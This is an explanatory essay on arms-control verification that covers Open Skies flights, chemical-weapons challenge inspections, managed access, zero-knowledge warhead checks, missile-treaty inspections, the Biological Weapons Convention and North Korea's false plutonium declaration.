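A camera records finer detail from a lower height, so one that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres from 1,000. Members therefore test each type of aircraft together with its sensors. Every sensor has a minimum height below which the crew may not use it, and a better lens raises that minimum.

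The smallest detail the camera can separate is about 30 centimetres across, so a battle tank, roughly 7 metres long without its gun and 3.5 metres wide, covers about 23 by 12 of these details. The Deep Cuts paper describes this resolution as enough to tell tanks from other armoured vehicles and from artillery. A person seen from above is about half a metre across the shoulders, so an analyst might notice a dot. A face is narrower than the smallest detail, and the letters on a number plate are far too small to read.

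The Fulcrum, an American news site, describes the limit on image resolution as intentional, because the treaty's purpose was to build trust, not to spy. The governments probably wanted to protect their own military secrets, but the limit also protects private citizens. An official could not identify the people at a demonstration from Open Skies pictures, even if ordered to. Bostrom's freedom tags would record everything, so the wearer's privacy would depend on who was allowed to see the recordings and whether they obeyed the rules.

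However, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, which includes every member state, can relax the treaty's limit on sensor resolution without sending the treaty back to parliaments for ratification. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. During a reflection period lasting centuries, somebody would probably propose better cameras after every scare, and the limit would hold only if at least one member refused each time.

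Other rules stop the crew from following anyone. The aircraft must fly straight between the points in its plan and may not circle over a place or cross its own path. Suppose each of the 42 flights over Russia and Belarus had flown 6,500 kilometres, the longest distance the treaty allows from any Russian airfield, and photographed a strip 100 kilometres wide, the maximum for optical cameras. Together they would have photographed 27 million square kilometres, about one and a half times the area of the two countries. Even then, the average place would have appeared in a picture only once or twice a year.

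Open Skies is therefore still activity monitoring, though it comes close to population surveillance. The IAEA looks for a material defined in advance, such as plutonium, but an Open Skies crew has no predefined target and photographs everything under the flight path. However, the pictures are only useful for studying things as big as vehicles and buildings. The same flights would be population surveillance if the aircraft had sharper cameras and permission to circle over a city.

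### What members did with the flights

Flights under the treaty began in August 2002, and members made 67 in the first year. By October 2019 they had made 1,500, according to Woolf's *The Open Skies Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress. The European Leadership Network's *The ELN's group statement on saving the Open Skies Treaty* quotes a statement by retired commanders and defence ministers that puts the total at 1,517. About 500 of the flights went over Russia. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. Russia used most of its flights to look at Europe.

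Members can also invite extra flights in special circumstances. Ukraine did this in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. From that year on, dozens of flights were connected with the crisis, and some helped monitor activity along the border with Russia. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* records that the United States made another flight over Ukraine outside the normal quotas in December 2018.

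A government accusing its neighbour of moving troops may already have satellite pictures of them, but it often cannot publish the pictures without revealing how good its satellites are. Open Skies pictures are not classified, and they are hard to dismiss as forgeries because the accused state approved the cameras, had its own people on board and holds a copy. But the flights did not end the fighting in Ukraine, and they gave no protection against the full invasion of 2022 because Russia had left the treaty by then.

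### Kaliningrad, Georgia and two withdrawals

In 2014 a Polish crew made a very long flight over Kaliningrad, a Russian region of about 15,000 square kilometres between Poland and Lithuania. Russia had approved the plan and had people on board, but the flight disrupted civilian air traffic, and Russia then limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres. The treaty does not allow a member to impose such a limit alone, and the United States formally declared it a violation. The Deep Cuts paper accepts that the limit was irregular but argues that members could still observe the region properly. That seems right, since a 500-kilometre flight photographing a strip 100 kilometres wide could in principle cover three times the area of Kaliningrad.

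The dispute over Georgia arose from a rule that aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of a country outside the treaty. Russia recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent countries, so it kept flights ten kilometres away from them. Georgia believed that accepting this limit would mean accepting that the regions were not Georgian, and it stopped allowing Russian flights over its territory. In the negotiations over flights for 2018, Georgia refused any distribution that included a Russian flight over it, according to BITS (2018), a research group in Berlin. Because the members decide by consensus, there were no routine flights that year, despite a treaty rule that the previous year's shares continue in such a deadlock.

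In response to the Russian restrictions, the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) reports that the Trump administration also accused Russia of using its flights to identify critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe as targets. A picture at 30-centimetre resolution could help someone plan an attack on a power station, but so could a commercial satellite picture. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 and left the treaty that November.

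The American withdrawal created a problem that the treaty had not solved. The United States could no longer fly over Russia, but its allies could, and they might share their pictures with it. Russia wanted binding promises that they would not do so and that they would keep allowing flights over American bases in Europe. On 22 December 2020 it gave the other members until 1 January to agree. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin. Russia left on 18 December 2021.

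A president withdrew the United States from the treaty with six months' notice, but rejoining in the normal way would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

The treaty still has 32 members, according to the *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). But a Belarusian diplomat estimated that the two withdrawals had cut the area it covers by 80 per cent, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. Almost a third of all flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other, so Graef doubts that the remaining flights in Europe have much purpose. Belarus is still a member but has no observation aircraft. It says it asked Germany and Romania about using one of theirs, and they replied that talks were impossible in the current circumstances.

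Belarus blocked the final document at a review conference in October 2025. The Nordic and Baltic members said they looked forward to full implementation once Russia's aggression against Ukraine had ended (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna, *OSCC Review Conference*, 2025). According to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that European officials were willing to discuss restoring Cold War arrangements for preventing conflict, such as the Open Skies Treaty.

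### Do satellites make the flights unnecessary?

The United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other from space long before the Open Skies Treaty. Neither side would accept intrusive inspections in their first major arms agreements, although the methods were already known. They relied instead on national technical means, such as satellites, and in some cases promised not to interfere with them by hiding things or sending false signals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification* (2014) explains. It argues that insisting on every feasible check would have made those agreements impossible.

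A state with good satellites can photograph Kaliningrad without Russia's consent, and it keeps that ability if a country withdraws from the treaty. Commercial satellite images are about as good as those from the treaty flights. In 2017 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described the flight images as less detailed, and in 2020 the Deep Cuts paper called the two comparable. This suggests that the United States gave up little information when it left the treaty.

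Defenders of the treaty reply that most members have no spy satellites. For many members, including many NATO allies, the flights were the only way to collect their own overhead images, and The Wilson Quarterly (2021) makes the same point about smaller states. Aircraft can also fly below the clouds, and a crew can change its target more easily than a satellite operator can change an orbit.

Commercial satellite pictures weaken the argument about small states, since anyone can now buy them. But a buyer depends on the company and on the government that licenses it. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures supplied through a US government service. Members of the Open Skies Treaty have a legal right to copies of the pictures taken on treaty flights, and no single supplier can withdraw that right, although a state can still end the flights over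 its territory by leaving the treaty.

The better argument for the flights is that both sides accept the pictures. When one government publishes a satellite photograph, its opponent can call it a fake, and that claim becomes more plausible as convincing fakes become easier to make. The observing and host countries each hold a copy of Open Skies pictures, so anyone could check such a claim by comparing the two. The United States had the best satellites in the world, yet it made 18 flights over Russia in 2019 and booked the maximum for 2020. Part of the reason may have been to take allies along, which is also a use of shared pictures.

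This benefit is limited to disputes about what is on the ground. In the winter of 2021–22, companies published satellite pictures of Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Russia said it had no plans to invade, and many people believed it. Better or more trusted pictures of the same forces would not have settled whether Russia was telling the truth.

### Inspection without inspectors

A newer proposal combines satellites with cooperation from the country being inspected. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on inspectors visiting bases, but Russia suspended its participation and opposed further intrusive inspections. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, published by the Federation of American Scientists before New START expired in February 2026, proposes keeping the treaty's limits and checking them by "cooperative technical means". Each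 side would use its own or commercial satellites, and the other would arrange its weapons so that the satellites could count them.

A state would open the doors of its missile silos as a satellite passed overhead, to show which ones were empty. It would paint identifying marks on bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts did not count the same one twice. It could also uncover the top of a missile to display the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads. Analysts cannot tell a real warhead from a dummy in satellite images, but counting every cone as a warhead gives an upper limit on the number that missile carries at that moment. Analysts could also use radar satellites to look for unusual traffic around the places where states store their other warheads.

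The proposal resembles the practice of leaving sawn-up bombers in the open for the other side's satellites to photograph. Like the flights, it lets the owner choose what to uncover. A crew could mount more warheads after the satellite had passed, and launchers that never left a factory would not appear in any picture. More frequent passes would leave less time for cheating, and analysts could ask about missing or duplicate marks. The proposal concedes that some uncertainty would remain, but argues that governments could agree on it more easily than on inspections, and that China and other nuclear states might join a non-binding version.

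No government has adopted the plan. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Statement by OSCE PA General Committee on Political Affairs and Security officers* (2026), three legislators expressed concern that New START had expired without progress towards a successor.

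## Inspecting a suspected place on short notice

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a nerve-agent plant can look from above like any other chemical plant, so verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires inspectors on site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague routinely inspects plants that members have declared. To check for anything left undeclared, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a place in another member's territory. The OPCW must then send a team there without delay, and the suspected state has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested such an inspection.

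### One site, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the timetable. The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces both, as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes how 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical case to see how the rules would operate.

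The site is the Chamberlain Facility, a complex of about 50 buildings in the fictional country of Erehwon. The facility makes farm chemicals, and Erehwon has not declared any part of it. An American doctor reports that a worker told her a plant there was making poison gas. The United States also has an intercepted telephone call about missing ingredients, one of which is used in nerve agents, and infrared images of unusual activity at night, and it asks for an inspection. In the table, the times for logging vehicles and for the reports are calculated from the rules, and the others come from the scenario.

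| Step | Limit in the convention | At Chamberlain |
|---|---|---|
| Request reaches the OPCW | None | 1 July, 7.45 am |
| Executive Council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of the request | 1 July, afternoon; too few votes |
| Erehwon learns which site | At least 12 hours before inspectors land | 2 July, 4 am |
| First inspectors land | As soon as possible | 2 July, 5 pm |
| Erehwon must be logging vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing | 3 July, 5 am |
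| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 hours after landing | 4 July, 2 am |
| Inspectors go in | 108 hours after landing | 7 July, 5 am |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours after entry | 10 July, 5 pm |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team's return | About 14 July |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection | 9 August |

The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop an inspection only if it thinks the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. That takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so an inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. An abstention therefore helps an inspection go ahead under the chemical convention, but the test-ban treaty requires votes in favour, so an abstention there in effect counts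 against the inspection.

Most of the delay comes after the inspectors land. Erehwon proposes a slightly larger boundary around the site, as the rules allow, and the two sides have to agree on it. It also keeps the advance party near the airport until all 30 inspectors have arrived, which takes another day because the scheduled flights are nearly full. The drive takes five hours. Erehwon then points out that it does not have to let anyone in until 108 hours after the first landing, and the team waits outside for three more days. This long wait applies to undeclared sites, where a violator would most need the time. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors would have reached the perimeter within 24 hours and gone in after a briefing of at most three hours.

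Erehwon has 25 hours after learning the location before it must start logging departing vehicles, and it keeps the log itself until the inspectors arrive. The inspectors can then photograph the exits and look into departing lorries, but they may not inspect private cars or people leaving on foot. Iraq needed a convoy to move its calutron magnets out by the back gate, but a few flasks of nerve agent would fit in a car boot.

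But removing the chemicals is easier than removing every trace of them. While the inspectors wait, they can sample air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 metres wide around the perimeter. Tucker thinks the inspectors are unlikely to find shells filled with gas but might find a pattern of discrepancies that points strongly to a violation.

### Covers, closed doors and blind instruments

Once the team is inside, the two sides negotiate what it may see, building by building. The rules for this, called managed access, let inspectors answer one question about a site while its owner protects unrelated secrets. The owner may clear papers off desks, cover equipment, log off computers or let only one inspector into a room. It may also ask the team to see only a certain number of rooms, which the team chooses at random.

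At Chamberlain, the officials allow the team into five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory. If the inspectors choose at random and one room holds the evidence, they have a one in three chance of choosing it. If three rooms hold evidence, they have about a 74 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. Random choice works better against a large operation than a small one, as long as the owner can't clear a room after learning that it was chosen.

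On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The officials refuse because the inspectors have already had their five rooms. This is a poor reading of the rules, because an owner who limits access must still make every reasonable effort to show that the closed-off parts have nothing to do with the suspected violation. It could, for example, lift the corner of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The final report must also assess how far the owner cooperated, so the Council can use the refusal as evidence.

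The officials also refuse to let the team sample some drums of chemical waste, and offer waste water instead. The analysis has to run on "blinding" software, which hides the owner's commercial information. Under the convention, an owner can limit the result to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, or their breakdown products. This protects trade secrets well, but the analysis can miss banned weapons. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that the ban covers any toxic chemical that somebody intends as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Chlorine is not on the lists, so the software would not report it.

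Britain tried these methods at its own government sites. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. He advised hosts to admit ignorance instead of guessing, and not to be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt led. The trials mainly tested whether an honest owner could protect its secrets, and it is harder to learn from a rehearsal how well inspectors would do against a dishonest one.

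### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A nuclear warhead is the hardest object to inspect under managed access. A treaty that counts warheads, or requires states to dismantle them, needs a way to tell a real one from a dummy. The gamma rays from a warhead would show that it contains plutonium, but a full record of them would also reveal something about its design.

An information barrier is a box of electronics between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the radiation, discards the record and turns on a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. Each side has reason to distrust a box the other has made. The owner of the warhead might have hidden a switch in it that turns on the green light, and the inspector might have hidden a memory in it. A partial solution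 is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose one to use and another to take apart.

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. It uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The inspectors have one warhead that they accept as genuine and want to know whether another is the same. They shine a beam of neutrons through each warhead, and a grid of simple detectors behind it counts the neutrons that come through.

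Suppose that 1,800 neutrons would reach one of the detectors behind a genuine warhead. The owner, who knows the design, secretly loads that detector with 3,200 counts beforehand, so it reads 5,000 after the test. The owner loads every other detector to reach the same total, so the inspector sees about 5,000 everywhere, with the normal random variation of about 70. These equal readings contain no information about the design. If someone has replaced part of the warhead with a material that lets 2,300 neutrons through to the first detector, it will read 5,500, far outside the normal variation.

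The owner could hide this by loading only 2,700 counts for the fake. To prevent that, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector then decides at random which set to use with which warhead. Half the time the doctored set is placed behind the genuine warhead, where the detector reads 4,500 and reveals the cheating. The chance of cheating undetected through ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

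The test shows only that the two objects match, so two identical dummies would pass. The inspectors need a genuine warhead for comparison, and they could get one by picking at random from missiles on active duty, where a state is unlikely to keep dummies. The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016, Goldston, Glaser and colleagues reported a working version that used small metal cubes in place of warheads.

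### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

In February 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that wants tougher action against Iran, confirmed in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* that nobody had ever triggered a challenge inspection. Sudan has been the strongest candidate since then, but that case was still at the stage of questions and reports in the autumn.

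FDD thinks the main reasons are that the suspected state might refuse access or retaliate with a request of its own. Tucker notes that in the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay, but none of these accusations led to a request. States do seem to take the prospect of an inspection seriously. According to FDD, one reason Israel has never ratified the convention is that another member might request an inspection of its nuclear sites. But fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because many members have no chemical or nuclear secrets and could have made requests on behalf of others.

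Those states would still have to worry that an inspection might find nothing. The Chamberlain story ends with some unexplained ambiguities but no listed chemicals, and Erehwon's deputy foreign minister demands damages for bad publicity. Under the convention, the Council must consider whether a request for inspection was abusive and, if so, whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

Finding nothing at a suspected site is often only weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a state is breaking the agreement at a site, and that inspectors would find clear evidence of a real violation 30 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the government should still be about 74 per cent sure. But the suspected state would publicly present the result as proof of its innocence. The accusing government must also hand over the information behind its suspicion, which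 could expose an informant or an intercepted telephone line.

Governments have gentler options. A member can ask another to explain something suspicious, and the other must reply within ten days. Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, says it preferred help to accusation in its early years. At the end of 1999, almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, and the OPCW treated this as a shortcoming in implementation and sent people to help. He thinks its approach to compliance worked well until the war in Syria.

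Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack near Damascus. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile, but President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The OPCW responded with special missions and negotiated access for them. Its Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, investigated whether someone had used toxic chemicals but did not name the culprit. A joint body with the UN did name culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The OPCW's members then voted to give the organisation that job.

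These missions established much of what had happened in the attacks, but not whether Syria still had weapons. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* notes that the OPCW has never been able to confirm the country's 2014 declaration. A challenge inspection would have been the natural way to find out. In April 2018 a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France responded by bombing sites that they linked to the chemical programme. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asks why Washington did not request an inspection instead. Washington evidently had sites to name, but OPCW inspectors had visited one of them, a research centre at Barzah, twice in 2017 under a special decision of the Council and had found no forbidden work there, so there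 was a real risk that a challenge inspection would also find nothing.

Inspectors got better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. According to OPCW (2026), a team visited a military base that January that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The new government has supported 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In July, members restored the voting rights that Syria had lost in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). As in South Africa, the government's openness made checking much easier.

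A more hopeful explanation for the lack of requests is that states keep the rules because a challenge inspection might catch them. This deterrence may work on some states, and it would be hard to observe. But it doesn't explain why nobody sent challenge inspectors to Syria, or why so many accusations against Iran and Russia led to no such inspection. Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts already feared that an unused power would lose its credibility. Each year without a request also makes an eventual request a more serious accusation.

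The question of whether to request a challenge inspection has come up again over Sudan. According to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), the Washington Post reported in September 2026 on documents describing a Sudanese army stockpile of 290 chemical munitions. Sudan denies using such weapons. Former OPCW officials who interviewed eight witnesses found credible signs of exposure to toxic chemicals but could not establish that weapons had caused it. Human Rights Watch (2025) had already urged members to support a challenge inspection. Several governments have instead asked Sudan for an explanation, according to The National (2026).

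A visit could be useful because the strongest evidence may be the equipment. Finding chlorine would prove little, since it is commonly used to treat water, but Gareth Williams, a former OPCW official, told The National that adapting gas canisters to disperse a toxic gas would itself be a breach. Inspectors would need money and safe passage through a civil war, however. The OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid, and may have to pause its work in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

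### Inspections that accuse nobody

The United States and the Soviet Union found it much easier to use short-notice inspections under their missile treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Inspectors gave 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after they had landed. The host then had nine hours to get them there, whereas Erehwon could take four and a half days to open its gates.

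The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in 1994, allowed each side up to 15 inspections a year to check declared numbers and 10 to count the warheads on missiles. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 a year in total. The two sides had carried out 328 inspections under New START by March 2020, when the pandemic halted them. Russia then refused to resume them.

These inspections also relied on managed access. To count warheads, inspectors chose a missile at the base, and the host could cover its warheads so that only their number was visible. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one, while each missile was inside a closed canister. They measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall, which formed a different pattern for three warheads than for one.

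A yearly quota avoids most of the problems that have kept the challenge inspection unused. Nobody has to accuse anyone, since both governments expect the visits. Neither has to fear a retaliatory inspection, because the other side will inspect it anyway, and an inspection that finds nothing is routine. Inspectors also get practice. A reflection period that depended on inspections would probably do better with a fixed number of surprise visits every year than with an inspection power reserved for emergencies.

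But quotas worked between two countries with similar arsenals, and mostly at sites on an agreed list, which would not have included a hidden missile factory. The INF inspections also ended in 2001 under the treaty's own terms, so they could not help when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Surprise visits make it risky to cheat at listed sites, but inspectors still need a separate way to reach unlisted ones.

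### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

Part of the difficulty is dual use: the same materials, equipment and skills serve both peaceful and military purposes. Trapp explains that chemical inspectors have to rely on spot checks and risk assessment, because chemistry rarely allows the strict accounting used in nuclear safeguards. Accounting is even harder in biology. Plutonium does not multiply, so a missing kilogram must have gone somewhere, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and sterilise its tanks afterwards. A tank that grows anthrax bacteria for a vaccine can also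 grow them for a weapon. The work's purpose determines whether it is legal, and inspectors have to infer that purpose from evidence such as the amounts produced and how staff process them.

Large programmes leave clues. UN inspectors in Iraq became suspicious partly because the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for almost two decades, although it was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official texts. From the early 1970s it built a secret network that employed tens of thousands of people, many in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and many foreign scientists believed this explanation.

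Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described weapons work that Western intelligence had largely missed. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At one, they found a steel test chamber with dents that looked like explosion marks, which their hosts blamed on careless workmen. At another, a staff member told the British inspector David Kelly about work with smallpox virus, which only two laboratories in the world were allowed to keep, but more senior staff then denied it. The visitors left convinced that there was a weapons programme, but without proof that would have persuaded anyone else.

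Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped organise the concealment. In late 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites and, by his own account, saw no sign of a weapons programme there. He moved to the United States the next year, changed his name to Ken Alibek and told American officials far more than the visits had revealed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed.

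In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange further visits. They went to several civilian sites in each other's countries, but the Russians used the visits to private drug companies to make accusations of their own. The arrangement broke down before Western inspectors had entered Russia's military biological laboratories. Given this history, Erehwon's tactics at Chamberlain look quite realistic.

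Other governments tried to add inspections to the convention in negotiations in Geneva from 1995. Britain, Brazil, Canada, Australia and others held trial visits at vaccine plants and similar sites, and generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. The 2001 draft combined declarations, routine visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence and company secrets at risk. Supporters replied that it would make cheating harder and give governments a way to pursue suspicions.

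The Soviet case partly supports both. The 1991 visitors knew where to go and what to ask because Pasechnik had told them, but they still could not prove their case. A state that had to declare its largest fermentation plants and open them to repeated visits would have found it harder to run a programme on the Soviet scale, though a small team with a few flasks would probably have escaped detection under the draft too. The talks collapsed, and members still exchange information about their laboratories each year, but nobody is assigned to check it.

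## When a violation is found or inspectors are shut out

In 1961, while governments were arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what anyone would do after detecting a violation. In *After Detection—What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that a government tempted to cheat considers both the chance of getting caught and whether the other side's response would outweigh the benefits of the violation. Iklé feared that democracies would respond weakly, since the evidence would rarely be complete and few politicians would want to announce that their treaty had failed.

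The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but its board of 35 governments can declare that a state is breaking its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. As the Office of Technology Assessment explained, the Council can then make binding demands and, as a last resort, authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either step.

Inspectors caught a false declaration by North Korea within months, but the country still built nuclear weapons. In Iran, inspectors had measured nearly all of the most highly enriched uranium when Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites.

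### Ninety grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. That May it declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. It put the amount at about 90 grams, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. Inspectors then wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and sent the dust for analysis.

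Analysts could tell from the dust when the plutonium had been separated from spent fuel. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemists who extract the plutonium leave the americium behind, so newly separated plutonium contains almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, about 10 after two years and about 16 after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the plutonium in the dust should have dated from 1990. The analysts found several ages, which pointed to separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

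The plutonium and the waste that inspectors sampled also did not match. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. Chemical separation does not change that share, so a batch of plutonium should match the traces left in its own waste. The mismatch meant that North Korea had plutonium, waste, or both that it had not shown the inspectors.

This showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The IAEA said that the missing plutonium might be grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought there could be enough for one or two bombs, partly because the reactor had shut down in 1989 long enough for its operators to replace much of the fuel.

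### The special inspection

Waste from the undeclared batches would have helped settle the question. American satellite photographs showed two places near the reprocessing plant that looked like waste stores, and North Korea seemed to have tried to disguise them with earth and landscaping. It said they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work.

In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both sites, using a power that the agency's board had reaffirmed a year earlier, after Iraq. The IAEA can request a special inspection itself, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical convention requires one government to accuse another. The IAEA had never before pressed for a special inspection against a state's wishes, and it does not seem to have done so since.

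Blix showed the photographs to the board, which gave North Korea a month to agree. On 12 March North Korea instead gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea cited American military exercises with South Korea and the IAEA's alleged bias.

The board reported the case to the Security Council in April. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and admit the inspectors, but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. The United States opened direct talks, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea still did not let inspectors into the two suspected sites.

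A year later North Korea destroyed some of the remaining evidence without hiding any plutonium. In May 1994 the reactor's operators began to unload its roughly 8,000 fuel rods. Inspectors wanted to set aside rods from known positions, because a rod that had been in place since the reactor started would contain more fission products than one put in during 1989. The operators mixed the rods up as they took them out, so the inspectors could still count them but could no longer use them to work out the reactor's history.

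The Clinton administration prepared to seek sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war, and considered bombing Yongbyon. It expected very heavy casualties if fighting spread to South Korea. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with a North Korean offer to freeze the programme.

### An eight-year freeze

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its reactor and reprocessing plant, and halted work on two much larger reactors. In return, a group of countries led by the United States would build it two power reactors of a type less convenient for making bomb material, and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon, watched the frozen buildings and put seals on the canisters holding the 8,000 rods. The two suspected waste sites would stay closed to them until much of the construction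 on the new reactors was finished.

Critics complained that the deal rewarded a violator for going part of the way back to obligations it already had. They had a point, and other governments could have concluded that violations would earn them concessions. But the two unfinished reactors, which outside analysts estimated could have made more than 200 kg of plutonium a year, or over 25 significant quantities, never ran. By the time the freeze ended, they had decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned them.

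The Agreed Framework concentrated on plutonium, and the inspectors at Yongbyon had no right to search the rest of the country for work on other ways to make a bomb. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence that it was trying to enrich uranium. They said the North Koreans admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The fuel shipments stopped. In December North Korea broke the seals, covered or disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was out of the NPT, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice period in 1993.

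People still dispute whether Washington should have handled this differently. Its suspicion about enrichment was broadly right, since in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. But in 2002 enrichment was probably years away from producing a bomb, while the fuel rods under seal already contained perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. North Korea said it had finished extracting that plutonium by mid-2003. The power reactors were also years behind schedule, which weakened any reason North Korea had to wait.

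The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 and took no action. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Council condemned a rocket launch. The first test came more than fourteen years after the false declaration, so a lack of warning cannot explain the failure.

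The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1995 that a state could stockpile material under safeguards and then withdraw from them to make weapons. North Korea did nearly that with the 8,000 rods. A treaty for a reflection period would face the same problem if it let a member build up forbidden capabilities in a permitted form and then leave on three months' notice.

### Watching North Korea from outside

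The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it can still notice a lot from satellite images and public sources. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) describes how the agency identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon. In June, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a centrifuge hall, and analysts matched them to a new two-storey building in satellite images. They estimated that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. They also saw signs that an annex to another plant, at Kangson, had started operating in January.

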